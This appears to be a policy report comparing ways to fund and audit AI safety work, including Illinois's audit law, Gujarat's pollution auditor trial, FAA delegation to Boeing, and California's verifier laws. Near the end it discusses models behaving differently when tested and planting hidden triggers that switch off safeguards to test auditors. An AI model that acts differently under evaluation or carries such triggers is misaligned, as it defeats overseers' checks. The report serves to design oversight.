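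A fund is better placed to pay for work that a developer has reason to avoid. It could finance a test that might embarrass several companies, repeat a company's published experiment, or pay auditors from a common pool so that no company pays its own, as researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A company that pays into a fund also cannot meet its obligation by relabelling product improvements as safety work. The fund's managers still have to judge whether proposals are safety research, but they can turn down a doubtful project before anyone spends money on it.

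Paying into a fund could, however, weaken a company's own safety work, because finance directors might treat the levy as the company's contribution and cut the safety team to cover it. Grants to universities would not replace the engineers who monitor a model in use. Britain's gambling companies have less room to make such cuts because the Gambling Commission imposes separate duties on them and can revoke their licences. The Commission also calculates the levy from takings that companies already report to it. Britain added its levy to a working regulator, so its experience provides little evidence about whether a levy could replace one.

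### The two rules applied to an AI developer

Imagine a developer that lost $2 billion one year and $1 billion the next, then last year made a profit of $600 million on revenue of $4 billion. This year its revenue will be $12 billion, and it spends $100 million on safety.

Under India's rule the developer owes nothing, because it lost an average of $800 million a year over the three years. If that average later rises to a profit of $2 billion, the developer will have to spend $40 million, which is $60 million less than its current safety budget. India's ten generous companies cut their spending about two-thirds of the way down to the minimum. If the developer did the same, it would cut $40 million and still spend 50% more than the law required. This is only a rough guide, because those ten companies were much closer to their minimum.

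At Britain's online rate of 1.1% of last year's revenue, the developer pays $44 million this year whether or not it makes a profit. If half went to outside testing, as half of the gambling levy goes to treatment, this one company would provide $22 million, more than twice the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre. But the $44 million is under 0.4% of this year's revenue, because the company's revenue has tripled. DCMS based the levy on past revenue to avoid refunds and top-up bills, which is sensible for betting shops. An AI levy would do better to use an estimate of current revenue and correct the charge later.

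Lawmakers could also combine the two, as India has done since 2021. A developer would spend its quota on its own safety research, under strict rules about what counts, and pay whatever remained at the deadline into a public fund. The company could still do the research that only its own staff can do, and would gain nothing by leaving the quota unspent. This would still need an inspector to catch companies relabelling other spending as safety research, as a simple spending minimum does.

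### The call for global funds

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries, including Bengio, called for global AI safety and verification funds. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute, and the funds would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. They would pay for safety research and for ways to check a developer's claims, such as that its test results are genuine or that promised safeguards are in place, without exposing its secrets.

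Verification is a good subject for a common fund, because a developer has little reason to pay for tools that outsiders will use to check it. But the Venice statement did not set required contributions, so the funds would start with the same weakness as Britain's old gambling donations. No international body can tax AI companies, so each government would have to charge the developers in its own territory and agree with the others on who awards the grants. The United States and China would also both need to accept the results as reliable.

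## Illinois's required yearly audit of AI developers

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or Senate Bill 315, will make the largest AI developers in Illinois hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed the state's rules and its own safety plan, but won't assess whether its models are safe.

### Which companies need an auditor

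The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. When California set the same compute and revenue thresholds in 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counted five companies above them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Because a developer must exceed both thresholds, a laboratory with a very large model but no revenue would not need an auditor.

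From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a fee before it develops or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers the company's offices, owners and contacts, but not its models. The duty to write and follow a safety plan, or framework, begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

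### What the auditor examines

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as a check on compliance with the Act's obligations, but the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed limits it to Section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models and the summaries of internal risks, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident and the whistleblower protections are outside Section 10. An auditor may still come across a late incident report, since the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents, but the audit does not include checking the deadline.

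The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on it, their conflicts of interest, the audit method and the kinds of information reviewed.

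Developers must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act. The audit clause does not mention the model itself or interviews with staff. A developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises, forbid them to copy or take notes, and bind them to confidentiality. These limits protect real secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding that the company disputes.

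### A company can comply and still release a dangerous model

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards if tests show that a model improves amateurs' plans for a dangerous experiment by more than a set amount. If the developer had set that threshold very high, a model could help amateurs a good deal without triggering the safeguards, and the auditor would report substantial compliance.

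The company can also change the threshold, because the Act lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could raise the threshold on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and publish the change on 30 March. The public would eventually see what had happened, which might embarrass the company, but the auditor would have no breach to report.

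The Act does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside testers, and its report on a new model must state how far they were involved, but it can report that they were not involved at all. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, generally requires independent evaluators to test the model itself for each systemic risk.

One part of Section 10 could lead an auditor to judge safety. If a company publishes a claim that its model poses little risk of helping to make a weapon, the auditor has to consider whether the claim is materially misleading, which would be hard without looking closely at the test results. The auditor need not decide whether the claim is true, because the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. But an ambitious auditor could still use this part of Section 10 to ask how good the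 company's tests were.

A narrow audit is still useful because companies sometimes break safety promises. If OpenAI had included its pledge of 20% of its computing power in a framework under this law, an auditor with access to the computing budgets might have reported the shortfall within a year.

### Who sees the report and what a breach costs

The auditor delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and anything that might harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Even if the officials ask to see the report, they are entitled only to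 a redacted version.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue. A developer can be fined if it fails to have the audit, publishes a false statement, misses an incident report or breaks its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A published report of broken promises would probably worry such a company more than the fine, especially if it was about to sell shares.

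### Why the companies supported it

The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. The Daily Herald reported that its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, for which governments had built safeguards instead of banning them or leaving them alone. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted the safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

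Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Act, as James and Chase Malackowski, founders of an AI assurance company, noted in an article carried by The Korea Times. Anthropic had explained its reasons a year earlier, when it supported California's law. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), it argued that without legal duties, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. The California law would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already followed. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

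OpenAI had been less supportive of state rules. In August 2025 it asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The Illinois Act partly grants this request. The emergency management agency is to designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the Act on incident reporting and independent audits, and a company that follows them will count as complying with the matching parts of the Act. This may help explain OpenAI's support. Both companies also had less to fear from an audit against a plan they write themselves than from an outsider's judgment of their models.

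### The audit clause that California dropped

California nearly required audits first, in a 2024 bill called SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025, a group of experts he had appointed after the veto recommended independent assessment of AI risks. The following month, an Assembly committee added yearly audits, starting in 2030, to a new bill, SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee allowed four years for a market to develop because critics had said that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards.

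The California draft was stricter than the Illinois law in some ways. Auditors would have judged both whether a company had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to support any meaningful conclusion, so they could have flagged a plan too vague to violate. Auditors who broke the rules could also have faced civil penalties, while the Illinois penalties apply only to developers. Before the committee's changes, the July bill also barred contracts that would stop a firm assessing a developer's risks from warning the Attorney General. The Illinois law protects a developer's own safety staff in this way but not its auditors, whom the developer may bind to confidentiality.

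Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the audit clause in amendments on 5 September 2025, a week before the legislature passed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that month that the bill had lost this and several other clauses "to address opposition concerns". CalMatters' transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records Wiener telling a hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the last amendments came out of negotiations with stakeholders and the administration.

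It is still unclear who insisted on cutting the audits. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had been involved in the individual edits, and a spokesperson said they could not answer. Several industry groups opposed the bill. BSA, a software trade association, did so in an August letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), while the bill still included the audit clause. In comments on other California bills, BSA had argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and a way to govern auditors' conduct. That is a fair objection to audits in 2026, but a much weaker one to audits in 2030. Companies that dislike being audited at all would have had reason to oppose either date.

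Without the audits, as Transformer pointed out, catching a company that broke its safety plan would depend almost entirely on someone inside speaking up.

### Who could do the audits

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for checking financial statements, but nobody has written an equivalent for AI safety plans. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, an arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat lenient.

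The big accounting firms are the obvious candidates to do these audits. They already examine companies against written rules and sign the results, they have thousands of staff, and the Act lets them hire technical experts. The Malackowskis think the difficulty is fitting that expertise into an auditing method. Independence is a second weakness, because large accounting firms also sell consulting. The audit clause would let a firm advise a developer on its safety plan one year and audit the plan the next, as long as it listed the conflict in its report.

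Non-profit evaluators understand the technology better. METR has studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The Malackowskis argue that the Act rules out many such groups because of their research relationships with developers. That seems too strong, since the clause bars financial interests and a shared research project need not create one. The computing credits that METR receives are a harder case, and the Act does not define "financial interest." METR and Apollo would also have to want the work, and checking whether a company published its documents on time makes poor use of their ability to test models.

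Money is becoming less of an obstacle for METR, which reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. If donors will pay the $71 million over several years, METR's yearly income has risen much less than it appears. Even so, the total is about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests AI models, has gone from 8 staff to about 30. Such firms can expand faster than a charity because they can sell to many customers, but some of those customers may be the developers they would audit. A firm of 30 could also come to depend on a single large contract, unlike a major accounting firm.

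University researchers depend least on the developers' fees, although some take research grants from them. But academics need to publish, and the Act lets a developer forbid them to take notes. They also lack the computing power to test large models. At the California hearing, Teri Olle of the advocacy group Economic Security California Action said that Stanford had about 300 of the chips needed and Microsoft had 1.8 million. An auditor reading files does not need the chips, so universities might do better as advisers to an accounting firm than as auditors themselves.

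The shortage of skilled evaluators is a stronger objection to compulsory model testing than to Illinois's audit, which needs fewer people. If each audit took ten people three months, auditing five companies would take the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time auditors a year. Testing the models would take far more, because that work grows with the number of models.

### What is left for the state

Officials will have to read the audit reports and decide whether to act on them, so the state will need staff who can recognise a weak audit. Developers' fees should cover the cost, so the emergency management agency's budget need not limit this work. For comparison, the California Legislature estimated that the state's emergency office might need a few million dollars a year to handle reports under SB 53, which by then no longer required audits. Hiring is likely to be harder than finding the money,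 because the Illinois agency mainly handles disasters.

The Act creates no licence or approved list for auditors, and no body that can disqualify a bad one. The closest check is the penalty for developers that fail to have an audit "as required". The Attorney General could presumably argue that a review by an unqualified or conflicted firm did not count. But that would require going to court over the meaning of "demonstrated competence", perhaps a year after the audit, and the penalty would fall on the developer rather than the auditor.

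Prosecuting a developer for breaking its framework would also be difficult because the most useful evidence may be redacted. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if they reach officials, so legislators evidently expected that to happen sometimes. But the audit clause gives officials no right to demand these documents, so the Attorney General would need to obtain them through an investigation or a lawsuit. The California estimate put the cost of enforcement staff at no less than the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would pay for one or two lawyers, while a developer could spend that much on its defence in a week.

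### Whether a profession will form

Supporters of compulsory audits reply that qualified auditors will appear once the law creates demand for them. The California committee made this argument when it chose 2030, and added that government should encourage markets that serve the public good when ordinary demand does not. The Malackowskis offer three examples from American history. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical goods that were burning down buildings. The Chicago Board of Trade created standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect each load. After the crash of 1929, the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 built a profession around checking companies' accounts. The Malackowskis' own firm would gain from similar growth in AI auditing.

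The examples give the argument only partial support. In the first two, people worked out how to test a wire or grade a load of wheat before anyone relied on the certificate, and private demand drove the work. The securities laws are closest to what Illinois has done, but accounting was already an established profession when they passed, and New York had licensed accountants since 1896. Illinois has required the audit before anyone has agreed how to measure whether a safety plan is adequate. Demand from five companies may produce firms that are good at checking paperwork, which is what the Act requires, but it gives them little reason to get better at testing models.

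A requirement can still help. Accounting firms will not invest in a method for a service that nobody has to buy, and the first public reports will let outsiders compare audits and complain about bad ones. The state could speed this up by setting standards for auditors. A 2025 version of a California bill would have enrolled AI auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for their audits (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). Illinois has until January 2028 to add something similar. The power to remove auditors who sign off on careless work would matter more than enrolment.

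## What happens when companies pay their own examiners: pollution audits in Gujarat and aircraft certification at Boeing

Illinois will let each AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors for years, until a team of economists ran a trial to test the effect of having someone else choose and pay them. American aviation regulators went further and let an aircraft maker's own employees approve its aircraft on the government's behalf.

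### Audits that cost less than the tests

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with the results of official inspections, ordered yearly outside audits of the plants most likely to pollute. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the board.

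On paper, the scheme was stricter than the Illinois law. Audit teams needed a certificate from the board and had to renew it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose the certificate.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. The factories sued unsuccessfully to end the audits because the board did nothing with them.

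A ban on financial interests, like the one in Illinois, would not have removed the problem, because an auditor with no stake in a plant can still want the plant to hire it again next year.

### The trial

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year trial covering the 2009 and 2010 audits. It included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

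Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised this money, so the plants did not pay into the pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

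Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. This allowed the researchers to compare the two groups across eight pollutants:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
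| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (readings wrongly passed) | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors had often invented figures that would attract no attention. Boiler chimneys, for example, had a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 73% of plants were at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

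In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Because the same firms produced both honest and dishonest reports, the old system's failure came mostly from its incentives. The firms reported far more accurately on the assigned plants even though they were also selling audits to other plants, which still gave them a reason to seem lenient.

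The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on each other. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money if nobody repeated the readings, and a plant that still chose its auditor could go on looking for a lenient one.

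Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audit. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. For organic waste in water, the 0.21 reduction would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

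### What the board still had to do

The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, because the board was much more likely to penalize them heavily. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant up to one and a half times over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was more than ten times over. Plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from an honest report, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

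The reform therefore took over only part of a regulator's work. Private auditors gathered the information, and the new incentives made it accurate, but the board still enforced the limits, certified the auditors and punished the plants. Someone independent also had to assign the auditors, hold the money and arrange the repeat visits, which the researchers did during the trial. They estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

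Gujarat kept much of the new system. In 2015 the board issued guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that others must double-check the auditors' work, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the board also adopted predetermined fees. Whether the gains lasted is less certain. The trial ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people rechecking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

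In August 2025, India's national government took up the idea in its Environment Audit Rules, which provide for random assignment of auditors and are meant to supplement official monitoring, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains. A government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

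### Why the FAA let Boeing's staff act for it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner and certify each finished aircraft before it can fly passengers. It has delegated some of this work to industry for more than 50 years, because its staff is limited and manufacturers' engineers know their own products best. Other countries' aviation authorities do the same.

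For decades the FAA delegated certification work to individual engineers it appointed, some of them company employees and some independent consultants, and each had a contact at the agency. A programme created in 2005 let it authorise whole companies instead. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 delegates of its own, and their questions to the FAA mostly went through Boeing's managers and advisers. The FAA hoped the change would free its specialists to concentrate on new or risky designs.

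Boeing paid many of these engineers under both systems, so the larger change was in who appointed them and whom they could talk to. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. The engineer said that delegates used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

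The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. As the 737 MAX project went on, the office delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the design.

### What the inquiries found

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered new software, called MCAS, that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on only one such sensor, although the aircraft had two.

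Several of Boeing's delegates knew of warning signs and did not tell the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". That should have cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reaction times. Several delegates knew about the test, but no rule required them to report it. In 2016 another delegate asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS came on repeatedly. Boeing's engineers decided that this broke no requirement, made minor adjustments, and never passed the concern on.

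Boeing disputes a third finding. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says that in 2013 a delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing replied that its team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee's staff answered that, according to the meeting's record, the team would use that name only internally.

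In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure from the company, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure. It concluded that the FAA's engineers had been so little involved in the work that they may not have understood the aircraft well enough to assess it.

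The committee's staff accepted that delegation did not explain every problem with the 737 MAX. They found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over the aircraft's rudder cables. Boeing and the FAA both maintained afterwards that the certification had followed the rules. If it did, the case shows that following the rules does not guarantee safety, a gap the Illinois audit also leaves open.

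### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA now approves the individual delegates whom a manufacturer selects and gives them advisers at the agency. Supervisors at airliner makers may not interfere with delegates' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions about critical systems.

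The FAA also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, after the delegate had concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This was among hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024 at Boeing's factory and at a supplier, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine, the most the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate inquiry into Boeing, said the company could easily absorb such fines as a cost of business. The maximum fine under the Illinois law is almost the same.

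The FAA had stronger tools than fines. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 aircraft and limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 a month until October 2025. It had already taken back some of the work it delegated to Boeing, with its own inspectors issuing the airworthiness certificate for every finished 737 MAX from 2019 and for every 787 from 2022 because of production faults. Boeing kept its other delegated powers, which the agency renewed in 2025 for three years.

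The FAA gave Boeing back the authority to issue certificates in stages. In September 2025 it announced that the agency and Boeing would issue them in alternate weeks for some aircraft (FAA 2025). It compared the results over the following months, and later reported that the quality findings were similar whether the FAA or Boeing had issued the certificates (FAA 2026). Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued all certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, while the FAA continues to inspect production.

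The alternate weeks were a rough version of Gujarat's repeat visits. Lenient delegates would probably have reported fewer faults in Boeing's weeks than the FAA's inspectors found in theirs. But the comparison was weaker than Gujarat's, because the two groups examined different aircraft and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them. It also tested only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. The delegates' failure over MCAS concerned the design itself. Judging a design is harder, and much closer to what an evaluator of a new AI model would have to do.

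### Repeating a check on an AI developer

Gujarat's pooled fees and assigned auditors would be fairly easy to copy in AI. With five large developers and a handful of qualified evaluators, random assignment would add little and might send a specialist in biological weapons to a company whose main risk was hacking. A public body could instead match auditors to companies by skill, as long as the developers had no say in the choice. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they surely would at an AI company.

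Repeat checks would also suit the Illinois audit, which mostly involves reading files. A second team could read the same safety plan, test records and release approvals and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Repeating a fifth of the audits, as in Gujarat, would mean rechecking one company a year. If an audit takes ten people three months, the repeat would add two and a half full-time jobs. The second team would need the same legal right to see the files as the first, and the company would have to keep those files.

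Tests of the model itself are much harder to repeat. The engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and compared the result with a fixed limit. Two competent, honest teams could disagree about whether a model helps with a biological weapon, because the answer depends on their prompts, the tools they give the model and how long they keep trying. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might reward auditors for using the most predictable test. Suspicious patterns would also be difficult to spot. Clustering just below Gujarat's limits stood out among hundreds of readings, but a few developers would produce only a few results a year, each measured against the company's own threshold.

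Another way to check auditors is to change something secretly and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention this idea from economic theory and say that repeat readings served the purpose well enough for pollution, but it may suit AI better. A regulator could have engineers build hidden faults into copies of a model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and pay auditors partly by how often they find such faults. This would measure an auditor's skill without anyone needing to know the real model's true risk, though an auditor who finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

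A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Gujarat's plants could similarly run their cleaning equipment on the day of an audit, because they knew when the auditor was coming. Surprise visits solved that problem, but a second team testing a model could trigger the same change in behavior, so both teams could honestly report the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Catching this would take records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, which the developer holds, or tests realistic enough to pass for ordinary use.

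### Who could take the work back

When the FAA lost confidence in Boeing's delegates, its own inspectors took over issuing airworthiness certificates and kept doing so for years. Illinois could not step in this way to redo a bad audit, because its emergency management agency has no staff trained to do one. The American testing centre has some of the expertise, but neither it nor the British institute has the legal power to step in.

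Aviation's arrangement might still be useful inside AI companies. A law could make some of a developer's safety staff answerable to the government, as Boeing's delegates are to the FAA. These staff would know the models better than any visiting examiner and would see them before release. But the 737 MAX case suggests that the government would have to approve these people itself, speak to them directly, and require them to report anything alarming, whether or not it broke a rule. The government would also need experts who could understand their reports.

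The EU's AI Office comes closest to the FAA's position because it has the legal power to repeat an evaluator's work. The office will have to do some of the testing regularly to stay capable of repeating that work, because the FAA's engineers had delegated so much of the 737 MAX's certification that they may no longer have been able to judge the aircraft.

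## California's state-approved verification organisations

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that let California decide who is fit to check AI systems. Senate Bill 813 has a state agency approve "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of an AI system or model. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. California will be able to disqualify auditors, which Illinois cannot do, but unlike Illinois it does not require developers to hire one.

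Both laws give the work to the Government Operations Agency, whose departments include the one that manages the state's own technology.

### Approval under SB 813

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not require any company to hire a verification organisation or have an audit to develop or run an AI system in the state. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

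Companies, universities and non-profits can apply for approval. An applicant must set out its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency writes the detailed criteria, but must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An assessed company may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That condition would not have helped in Gujarat, where auditors were lenient because they wanted the factories to hire them again.

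The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an approval. It must consider grounds such as false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the verifier's competence or integrity.

The agency may have trouble discovering such failings. Each verifier sends the agency a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but the report need not include the verifier's findings. A verifier could conclude that a model gives amateurs real help with a pathogen, and the state might never learn of it. SB 813 also gives verifiers no right to see a developer's models or files, so their access depends on the contract.

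SB 813 also does not set a standard for a safe model. The agency has to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but each verifier proposes its own tests, so the state could approve two verifiers that would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The legislature gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. Governor Newsom brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027 in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

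### The register under AB 1405

AB 1405, whose signed text is on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon seems to fall outside it.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. Newsom's order directs the agency to have the register running by 1 December 2027 but does not change the date of the ban. For frontier developers, the ban will apply only to audits they choose to have, because California removed the audit requirement from its 2025 safety law, SB 53, before passing it.

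An auditor can register easily by supplying its business details, a description of up to 500 words, and a procedure that names the standards it uses. The agency does not test auditors' competence, and it must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

The conduct rules are more demanding. An auditor may not check its own work, including any control or system it designed for the client. This would stop a firm from helping design a developer's safety procedures one year and auditing them the next, which Illinois allows if the firm discloses it. Anyone who had a material role in the work under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it.

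The rule on moves in the other direction, from auditor to client, is weaker. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The signed law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a lenient report and ask the client for a job a few days later.

The auditor's report must cover deficiencies and any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. It goes to the company, which does not have to publish it or send it to the state. In Illinois, by contrast, developers must publish a redacted version.

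Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, refer the case to the Attorney General, and remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. If the big accounting firms do most of the audits, that board, which specialises in accounting, will handle much of the discipline.

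Even this register will be expensive to run. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is between half and all of the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre, although the register involves no testing of models. Registration fees can cover the cost of AB 1405. Earlier drafts of SB 813 also included such fees, but the signed version does not.

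### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea in a 2023 paper.

The argument for state-approved verification organisations is based on the weaknesses of the two usual approaches, government rules and industry self-regulation. Officials don't know enough about AI to write detailed technical rules, and such rules would soon be out of date. Companies do know enough, but the public has little reason to trust rules that companies write for themselves.

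Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set only the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of some harm. It would license private regulators that could show their methods achieve that outcome, and would require AI companies to hire one. Companies could choose between regulators, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

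In the pathogen case, the government might rule that no model on sale may raise an amateur's success rate in planning a dangerous experiment by more than five percentage points. One private regulator might make its clients filter their models' answers, while another might make them remove dangerous biology from the training data. The government would not need to know in advance which method works better, because it would only measure how much each model helped amateurs.

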